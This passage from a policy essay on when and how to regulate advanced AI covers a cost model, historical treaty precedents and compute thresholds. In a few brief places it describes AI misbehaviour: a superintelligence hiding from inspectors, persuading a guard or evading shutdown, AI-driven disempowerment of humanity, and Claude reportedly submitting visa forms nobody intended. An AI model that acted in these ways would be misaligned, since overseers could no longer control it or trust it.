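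Legislatures are also slow. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the last century of progress squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

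Waiting could also miss a chance to pass rules. Amodei says policymakers are unusually willing to act now, because they have seen clear evidence of danger and the public is angry about unregulated AI. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. For these reasons, Amodei now wants binding rules, including outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He still wouldn't write rules today for systems as dangerous as nuclear material, but he wants governments to prepare to respond faster if such systems appear.

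### A small cost model

A little arithmetic helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let *c* be the extra cost of having a rule early, including the years in which companies follow it before anyone needs it. Let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives before a later rule could, *e* the share of the harm that the early rule would prevent, and *H* the size of the harm. Acting early is cheaper when

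*c* < *p* × *e* × *H*

Suppose the rule costs $10 billion, the harm would be $1 trillion, and the rule would prevent 20% of it. If the danger comes first, the early rule saves $200 billion. Writing the rule early is therefore worth the cost only if *p*, the chance that the danger comes first, is above 5%, since 5% of $200 billion is $10 billion. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes when some of them change.

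| Case | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that the danger comes first | $10 billion | $20 billion | Act early |
| 2% chance | $10 billion | $4 billion | Wait |
| 10% chance, but the rule prevents only 5% of the harm | $10 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| 2% chance, but the harm is $10 trillion | $10 billion | $40 billion | Act early |

People who favor waiting mostly argue that *c* is higher than it looks or that *e* is lower, while those who favor acting early mostly base their case on *p* and *H*. People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive are largely disagreeing about *p*.

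The last row shows why Sarma and colleagues distrust this kind of reasoning. Anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a bigger catastrophe. The best protection is to estimate *e*, because if a rule would do nothing to prevent the catastrophe, *e* is zero and the size of *H* makes no difference.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe, such as *p*, have no solid basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise theory to calculate from. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war have much the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and governments still prepare for one. The model requires only a judgment about whether *p* is above or below 5%, but estimates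 differ by a factor of a hundred, so even that judgment may not be possible.

#### Adding what people learn by waiting

The model does not yet include the main appeal of waiting, which is that people learn more over time. But they also learn after a rule is passed. A legislature can pass a rough rule now and replace it later, so learning is a reason to wait only if the rough rule makes a better one harder to adopt.

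The comparison in the first row of the table changes if there is a further 10% chance that the danger arrives later, after there has been time to write a better rule that would prevent 60% of the harm instead of 20%. Being stuck with the rough rule would then cost an extra $400 billion if the later danger arrived, or $40 billion on average. A 50% chance of getting stuck adds $20 billion to the average cost of acting early, bringing it to $30 billion, which is more than the $20 billion cost of waiting. If the chance of getting stuck is only 10%, acting early costs $14 billion and is the cheaper option. The two options cost the same when the chance is 25%.

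Whether to act early can depend on how easily the legislature can change the law later, which was Collingridge's point about correctable decisions. Some early rules also help governments learn faster. For example, the disclosure laws that Anthropic supported in 2025 give governments information they can use to write the next law.

#### Why a conditional rule costs less

A conditional rule has the form "if a system can do X, then Y must be in place". It lowers *c* because companies pay for most of the safeguards only if the condition is met. Suppose $1 billion of the original $10 billion pays for testing and the other $9 billion for safeguards, and there is a 25% chance that at least one system will meet the condition. The expected cost is $1 billion plus a quarter of $9 billion, or $3.25 billion. Leaving aside the cost of getting stuck, acting early is now cheaper if *p* is above about 1.6%,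 instead of 5%. That includes the second row of the table, where *p* was 2%.

This result depends on how well the tests identify systems that meet the condition. If they missed half of those systems, the benefit in that row would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion. The cost would fall only to about $2.1 billion, because companies would still pay for all the testing, so waiting would again be slightly better. The safeguards also have to be ready in time.

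### Leaving problems to a later AI

The most extreme form of waiting is to work only on alignment now and leave everything else to superintelligence. On this view, no other rule will matter if the first superintelligence is misaligned and takes over, and an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people could today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that work on some problems can wait. AI may soon find possible drugs so quickly that extra years of searching by hand would add little. They also expect nanotechnology to come late enough that most of the preparation can be done later.

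Other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. It would then control the superintelligence that came later, so no one else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI might also damage public debate before it is good enough to help repair it.

Sometimes the chance to address a problem comes long before the problem itself. Treaties take years to negotiate, and political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years, so some of the people who will make the decisions may already be in office. Precedents can also last a long time. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the last major agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons.

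MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting example is a bargain between the United States and China. While neither country knows who will build superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. That is a good argument for making the deal early, but also a reason to doubt it would hold, since the winner would have the motive and the power to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible "in principle at least".

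Governments could make deferral work better. They could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave the question of settlement until AI could help with it. They could also let more of their staff use good models. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best public models. But anyone who hands a problem to a superintelligence first has to know that it is aligned, and they can't trust the superintelligence to certify that.

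### Measures that help in every scenario

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a method nobody has thought of yet. Governments could hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track what the systems can do, and set up forums for international coordination. In the model's terms, the net cost of these measures is low because they are worth something even if *p* is zero.

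For everything else, they would match the timing to the subject. Security rules should apply before a company releases a system, respond to what the system has shown it can do, and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, as long as governments already have a way to deliver it. They also suggest signs that should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or taking over more than half of AI research.

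They would be cautious about letting such signs trigger a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and outgrown one benchmark after another, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This is a weaker objection to conditional rules than it seems, because a milestone with no law attached can't trigger anything. Their more serious worry is that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people will argue about what a threshold means when a system crosses it.

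The advice is sensible, but it covers the easy decisions. A government should have some people who understand AI, whatever one believes about timing. Blocking the release of a model is a harder decision, because it would help in some scenarios and do harm in others. Sarma and colleagues also accept that many of their preparations won't be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

### Resilience and slow institutions

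Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different answer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They would then look for ways to speed up the trials, rather than ignore the delay or treat it as permanent.

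Kapoor and Narayanan consider resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, the most neglected defence. In the examples from their May essay, hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, companies that make synthetic biological material could screen orders more carefully, and governments could track access to dangerous materials. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker doesn't use AI. Restrictions on models are more fragile, because a single cheaper training method could make them useless.

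Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Building it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they don't think the American federal government is good at this. This is a bigger problem for their position than they acknowledge. If institutions are slow, they will also be slow to build defences, and attackers can strike a hospital before it has approved the budget for them. It therefore makes sense to start building resilience early, even for someone who expects AI's wider effects to come late.

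The AI Futures Project thinks slow institutions will matter much less. In its reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, it predicted that AI would begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. This would happen inside AI companies, which use their own models as soon as they can and face little regulation, so slow adoption in hospitals would not delay it. Even in medicine, the group points out, many doctors started using ChatGPT without waiting for their institutions to decide.

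The group says that its growth curves are continuous but very steep, although people often describe the growth as a sudden jump. It compares the curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". The group also doubts that ordinary security would hold against an opponent much more intelligent than the defenders. Better patching may stop a criminal with a chatbot but might only delay a hostile superintelligence.

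Both sides still want transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies".

### What would divide the two sides

The evidence to watch for is a sharp speedup in AI progress once AI systems can do open-ended AI research on their own. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, but code is often easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep giving AI agents research problems that have no easy check. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

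If later agents succeed, and improvements that used to take a year start to take a month without a matching increase in staff or computing power, that would be strong evidence for the AI Futures Project's loop. If the agents succeed but progress continues at about the old pace, something else is limiting it, perhaps the time that experiments take. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept that progress had sped up and still expect the effects on society to be slow, since they think most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use. But they would have been wrong about how fast the systems themselves can improve.

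Outsiders may not notice when AI starts to speed up AI research. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI is doing, but may be reluctant to share the figures with competitors or regulators. A law requiring frontier developers to report these figures would cost little, and both those who want rules early and those who want to wait for evidence would learn from it. It would have to pass before the speed-up began, because Congress might be too slow to pass it afterwards.

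## What happened to earlier rules written before a technology arrived

Governments and scientists have faced the choice between early and late rules before, including for atomic energy, weapons in orbit, engineered DNA, deep-sea mining and blinding lasers. Of the five resulting sets of rules, two have lasted roughly as written, two needed heavy revision, and one never took effect.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

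By June 1946 the United States had used two atomic bombs, and no other country had one. Nuclear power and the arms race were still to come. In a speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American delegate Bernard Baruch told a United Nations commission that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch.

Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise misuse. Its monopoly on dangerous activities would have made inspection simpler, because an inspector who found a dangerous plant run by anyone else would have known it was illegal without working out what it was for. No country could have used its UN veto to escape punishment.

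The plan also allowed for incomplete knowledge. In March 1946, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* had included a chapter on "safe" and "dangerous" activities. Baruch said the line between them was "not hard and fast" and should move with new discoveries.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to start by banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow.

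The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them attribute the failure to Cold War tension, secrecy and worries about sovereignty, and one concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Better drafting might not have helped, since the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister weren't convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union was already secretly developing its own bomb with the help of espionage.

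The rules that eventually replaced the plan were much less ambitious. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries run their own reactors and accept inspections, and five of them keep their bombs.

### The Outer Space Treaty, 1967

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific and damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Governments now knew what such a weapon could do in space but had no way of finding one there. As Porteous (2025) recounts in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, a committee of President Kennedy's officials unanimously advised him against a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. They doubted anyone could detect a small warhead there and feared that foreign inspectors would learn about America's secret spy satellites.

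Kennedy overruled them. The Soviet Union also disliked inspection and had turned down a Western plan for it in 1957, according to the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) history of the treaty. When an American official told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would not insist on inspection, Gromyko quickly proposed a ban publicly. A UN resolution followed in October 1963, and its wording went into the treaty four years later. In Article IV, printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, countries promise not to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit or install them on celestial bodies.

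The first argument over the wording came within a year. The Soviet Union was testing a system that would send a warhead part of the way round the Earth, and the Johnson administration had to decide whether that counted as placing it in orbit. According to The Space Review, the administration said publicly that the system did not violate the treaty. This avoided a confrontation but narrowed the ban slightly.

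No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since then. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Vladimir Putin denied, and the treaty provides no way to settle the dispute. Kennedy's officials had expected to reconsider inspection if circumstances changed, and one adviser said 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. More than 48,600 objects are now tracked in orbit, and the treaty's inspection clauses still don't cover any of them.

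Sensors have improved enough to make some checks feasible, but specialists who met in Geneva in May 2026 thought reopening the Outer Space Treaty was politically unrealistic, according to GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). An amendment binds only the countries that approve it, as *Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (2003) explains, so a country with something to hide could decline to approve it.

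### Recombinant DNA, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause the most worrying experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed. They wanted certain experiments to wait, but *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that they also offered safety guidelines and recommended that research continue.

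The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. These sorted experiments by estimated danger, prohibited a few kinds, and required stronger laboratory containment for riskier work. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines had some force because the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant for violating them. Private companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to make them law but passed none.

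The feared accidents didn't happen, and experiments testing the risk suggested it was much lower than people had assumed. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and kept relaxing them. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good laboratory practice.

### Seabed mining, 1982 and 1994

Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. In the 1960s and 1970s, many people expected companies to start mining them soon. One of the most famous mining ships of the time, the *Glomar Explorer*, was a CIA ship meant to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, with mining as its cover story.

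Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, set out how seabed mining beyond national waters would work. An international authority would license the mining and run a mining company of its own. Private miners would have to sell that company their technology on request, pay $1 million a year even before they produced anything, and keep within a production limit tied to growth in the world's nickel consumption. A later conference could change the system, and the changes would bind even countries that disagreed.

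The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign. Metal prices then fell, and mining looked further off. By 1994, governments had disagreed over the industry's finances for twelve years, and commercial mining had still not begun. That year, just before the convention took effect, they adopted a second treaty that dropped the production limit, the annual fee and the compulsory sale of technology. Officially the treaty "implemented" Part XI, so governments did not have to follow the convention's own amendment procedure. Most industrial countries then joined, though the US Senate did not approve either treaty.

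### Blinding lasers, 1995

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which held four expert meetings on the subject and published the results.

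In spring 1995 a Chinese company offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair, with a leaflet about its power to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser was also close to production. This news helped the campaign because officials could no longer treat the problem as distant. The United States, the last open opponent of a ban, changed its position on 1 September, and delegates adopted the protocol on 13 October.

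Much of the negotiation was about the phrase "specifically designed". American delegates thought it covered any laser with blinding as one of its functions, while the French thought it covered only lasers whose sole function was blinding. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the broader meaning into the text.

The delegations had more trouble defining blindness. Specialists told them that the usual eye-chart score measures blur, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway, so the protocol uses the eye-chart score, the only internationally recognised scale. Ten countries also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol therefore bans only use and transfer.

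The United States cancelled its rifle laser that same month. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls the protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon and says no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. The main fix came in 2001, when governments extended the protocol's parent convention to civil wars.

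The ban on blinding lasers is also rather odd. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the law still allows lasers that burn people to death.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Naming the forbidden thing | Seeing a breach | Who could commit one | Money at stake | Changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Fairly precise, with a movable line | Likely, if countries let inspectors in | A few governments | Uncertain hopes for nuclear power | Built in, never used |
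| Outer Space Treaty | Precise, except for what counts as orbit | Almost impossible in 1967, easier now | Two governments at first, more now | Little | Hard |
| DNA guidelines | Detailed lists of experiments | Difficult inside an ordinary laboratory | Hundreds of laboratories | Little in 1975, a lot by 1980 | Easy |
| Seabed mining | Precise | Easy, since ships stay over a site for months | A handful of companies and states | Supposedly enormous | Hard, so governments wrote a second treaty |
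| Blinding lasers | Precise after much argument | Injuries visible, manufacture hidden | A few arms makers at first | Little | Possible at review conferences |

How easily a breach could be detected mattered less than one might expect. Seabed mining would have been the easiest of the five to police, yet the countries with the mining companies still did not join the treaty. The bans on orbital weapons and blinding lasers have held without inspectors, probably because few governments badly wanted either. Armies could often use lasers that dazzle temporarily instead, as Crootof notes, and governments that wanted to threaten a city already had missiles.

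The Baruch Plan doesn't fit this pattern. The money at stake was uncertain, and the plan included inspectors and a way to change where the line was drawn, but it asked other countries to trust the only country that had the bomb. None of the columns records who is ahead when negotiations start. One of the studies in Hatz's review uses this case to warn that rivals are unlikely to see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

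### Which features AI shares

AI does badly on most of the columns. The leading companies already have enormous revenues, whereas seabed mining did not. Superintelligence is also harder to define than a warhead. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, doubts that the law can easily define in computational terms when a machine has come too close to a human mind, which anyone drafting a treaty against superintelligence would have to do. Only a few companies train the most capable models today, but if the methods keep getting cheaper, the number of possible rule-breakers will be closer to the number of DNA laboratories than to the two space powers of 1967.

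The evidence is mixed on whether outsiders could detect a breach. Hatz describes Baker's study of nuclear inspections. Baker thinks checking on AI could become about as manageable as checking on warheads if inspectors concentrate on the chips and governments develop the methods in advance. A rule for AI would probably need inspection more than the space and laser bans did, because so many companies and governments want more capable AI.

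Rule-writers have the most control over how easily a rule can be corrected. The NIH's DNA guidelines and Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention both turned out to be wrong in important ways. The NIH could correct its mistakes within three years because it could change the text itself, while correcting Part XI took twelve years and another treaty. Mistakes in the DNA guidelines were therefore much less likely to become permanent. But when an agency can easily relax a rule, companies can lobby it to do so. An AI regulator might face that pressure without the good evidence the NIH had that the danger was small.

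The laser case also suggests drafting rules for AI early, even if nobody is ready to sign them. A post on autonomous weapons from the ICRC (2019) describes a "viability window", in which states become willing to ban a weapon because its manufacture and use seem imminent. The window for lasers opened in 1995, but campaigners could use it only because they had spent nine years collecting medical evidence and trying out wording.

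### Objections to the comparison

#### Commercial value

Lasers designed to blind soldiers had no large commercial market, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider a ban on all military uses of AI infeasible for a similar reason, but think that limits on specific uses may be possible. The laser protocol worked this way, since it left armies free to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Limiting specific uses is harder with superintelligence, because the general ability that companies want to sell may also be what makes the system dangerous.

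Human Rights Watch has presented the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Crootof disagrees. She drew on her own study and a similar one to list twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, that armies don't use it yet and that violations can be identified. In 2015 only one of the twelve, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban on superintelligence would fare slightly better against the list, since no army has one yet.

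#### Ease of copying

Unlike uranium, a trained AI model can be downloaded. Sastry and colleagues, whose study Hatz also covers, acknowledge that releasing a model has no direct nuclear parallel. They would control the chips instead, though chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Scientists at Asilomar also worried about copying, because bacteria multiply on their own, and part of their answer was to use strains that would die outside the laboratory. A company could similarly design a model to run only on its own computers, but this safeguard would fail if someone stole the model and removed the restriction.

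Ord, also in Hatz's review, argues that even wartime security would not keep the key ideas behind advanced AI secret for long, citing the Soviet spies in the American bomb project.

#### Speed of change

The laser protocol took nine years from first proposal to adoption, and the EU had to revise its AI Act while it was still a draft because the technology had changed. One way to keep rules current is to write the duty into law and let an expert body update the limits, as Baruch proposed. He thought that body could set them properly only if it knew more about atomic energy than anyone else. AI companies know the most about their own systems, so a regulator would need access to those systems to do the same job.

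#### A technology that may itself act

Unlike a warhead, a superintelligence might hide from inspectors or persuade a guard to open a door. Chesterman notes that licences, liability and sanctions all assume that a state can compel obedience, but a superintelligence might anticipate any attempt to constrain it. Rule-writers can reply that their rules would bind the people who build such a system, before it exists, much as Baruch wanted to control the plants that make bomb material. That is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't help once the system is running. Even engineered bacteria, the closest precedent among the five cases, don't plan ways around controls.

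Hatz responds to objections like these by arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ a lot. A negotiator who learns that a nuclear inspection method wouldn't work on software, for example, knows not to rely on it. Hatz also thinks the old proposals make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once considered putting all dangerous atomic work under international control. One writer describes space in the mid-twentieth century as a "blank sheet" for global rules, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that neither space nor AI has ever been one.

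### Why five cases can't give a success rate

Two of these five rules have held, but the cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often early rules work. Historians write about them because they are dramatic or instructive, and many proposals that quietly failed are missing. Even in a random sample, two successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

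Replacing the laser protocol with the 1899 ban on dropping bombs from balloons would also change the count, to one success in five. Governments agreed to that ban for five years. When they met again in 1907, several of the powers with promising aircraft refused to renew it, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane.

Whether a rule seems to have worked also depends on when it is judged. Part XI looked like a failure in 1985 but much better in 1996, after most of the objectors had accepted the revised version. Nor can anyone know what would have happened without a rule. Perhaps no government would have kept nuclear weapons in orbit even without the Outer Space Treaty, in which case the treaty deserves less credit than it gets.

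## Defining which systems a rule covers

People drafting a rule for superintelligence can't examine one, as the delegates who banned blinding lasers could examine a laser. They can instead describe what it would be able to do, count the computations used to train it, or name the kind of company likely to build it. The crudest method is to leave "superintelligence" undefined in the rule, which became a worse idea in the United States in September 2026.

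### What happened to the word

On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". He had said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). He had also let his Truth Social followers choose between "super" and "superior". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

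The White House's order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has the same scope as existing federal law on AI. It borrows that law's definition, which the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and film recommendation software both meet that definition.

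Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was taking over "an existing term of art". The term already appears, oddly, on federal pages about ordinary AI. The page from NIST, the federal standards agency, is now headed *Super intelligence* (2017) and links to the AI Risk Management Framework. NASA's introduction to AI is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024).

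The legal effect is small so far, because statutes and existing contracts keep their wording and courts apply the definition in a law, whatever words an agency uses on its website. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects the practical trouble to come from using two vocabularies that only sometimes refer to the same systems.

Documents that don't define their terms are more vulnerable to changes in what those terms mean. Suppose a federal guideline forbids anyone to connect a super intelligence system to the power grid without human approval. In August, readers would have assumed this meant a future machine, but in October it covered the program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity. Officials would probably get used to ignoring the guideline before the systems it was meant for existed.

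Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress. If Congress wrote the broad meaning into law, legislators who wanted to regulate actual superintelligence would need another term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a June 2026 order that uses a different term, "covered frontier models", but it covers systems companies can already build.

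### Describing abilities in words

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the systems it covers by their abilities. A system counts if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they do. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

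Unlike the other approaches in this section, a definition like this applies no matter who builds a system or how. It would cover a superintelligence that three people made on cheap hardware, using a technique nobody has thought of yet.

The threshold is hard to define. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, criticizes the phrase "human-level AI" as unclear about which humans and which capabilities it means, and about how to treat the abilities in which AI is already superhuman. Sanders and Casar's first test has the same problem. It is also much easier to meet than the usual definitions of superintelligence. It requires matching people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to Legg's "minimal AGI", and a prosecutor could argue that models on sale today already do this.

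That would matter a great deal in court, because Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

The disempowerment test is narrower and comes closer to what people fear. It would cover a system that was bad at poetry but very good at taking over computer networks. But evaluators can't check for disempowerment directly, because a successful demonstration would be the disaster. They would have to infer the answer from smaller abilities, such as evading a shutdown.

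### Aguirre's three traits

Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad and adaptable range) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI matches or exceeds the most capable people in all three. He would make developers of full AGI strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if nobody proved they were careless. Developers of more limited systems could avoid that liability.

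The definition would exclude a self-driving taxi, which is autonomous but can't do unrelated tasks such as preparing a tax return. Suleyman's specialised medical systems would also fall outside it because they lack generality. So would a chatbot that only answers questions, which may be general and clever but acts only when prompted.

Unlike most definitions, this definition lets companies avoid the rule while keeping a product powerful, by leaving out one of the traits. Its obvious gap is dangerous specialized systems, such as one that only designs viruses. Aguirre would cover those with separate rules that are stricter for riskier systems.

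Autonomy is the hardest of the three traits to define, because a customer can add it. If a model asks for approval before every step, a short script that always answers "yes" makes it autonomous. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general systems still needed constant human oversight, and by October 2026 Claude had submitted visa forms that nobody intended it to submit. That could count as high autonomy or as medium autonomy with poor supervision. A court would need a scale for each trait and a way to classify systems that score high on two and medium on the third.

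Aguirre also asks for hard caps on computation, so he doesn't expect the three traits to do all the work.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of words or word-pieces in the training text.

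The six is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each word-piece. The computer first multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to show whether a model is above or below a legal threshold.

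Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion word-pieces of text, so that N = 4 × 10^11 and D = 1.5 × 10^13. Then

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the European Union's line of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each word-piece, and for these models N should count only the parameters in use. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, although its size on disk would be the same.

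### The thresholds in four texts

| Text | Threshold | The example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties if the developer's revenue is also above $500 million a year | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million a year | Not covered |
| MIRI treaty draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 | Banned |

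Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. The developer can argue that its model doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its autonomy and how many businesses use it. The EU therefore combines a numerical threshold with a written standard that rises as the best models improve.

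California's SB 53 draws a firmer line, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York's bill of June 2025 also had a spending test, set at $100 million of computing, but amendments later brought the law close to California's.

The treaty draft comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but inspectors would never have to apply that definition because the ban depends on the FLOP count.

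Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. They set the threshold low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Training either model would be illegal under the treaty, though both fall below the EU's threshold. The thresholds differ mainly because the EU wants to examine the most advanced models more closely, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building more advanced ones.

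They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside a monitored building. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in two weeks and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval process quite easily, but would need years to break the ban.

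### Why compute ages badly

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. After three years, a developer could reproduce a model that meets California's frontier threshold today while staying below the EU's lower threshold. Scher and colleagues also expect training to become more efficient, and warn that models trained at their limit may be "potentially much more" capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

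Fixed thresholds also end up covering too many systems. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models using over 10^25 operations, and regulators will spend their time on systems well behind the best.

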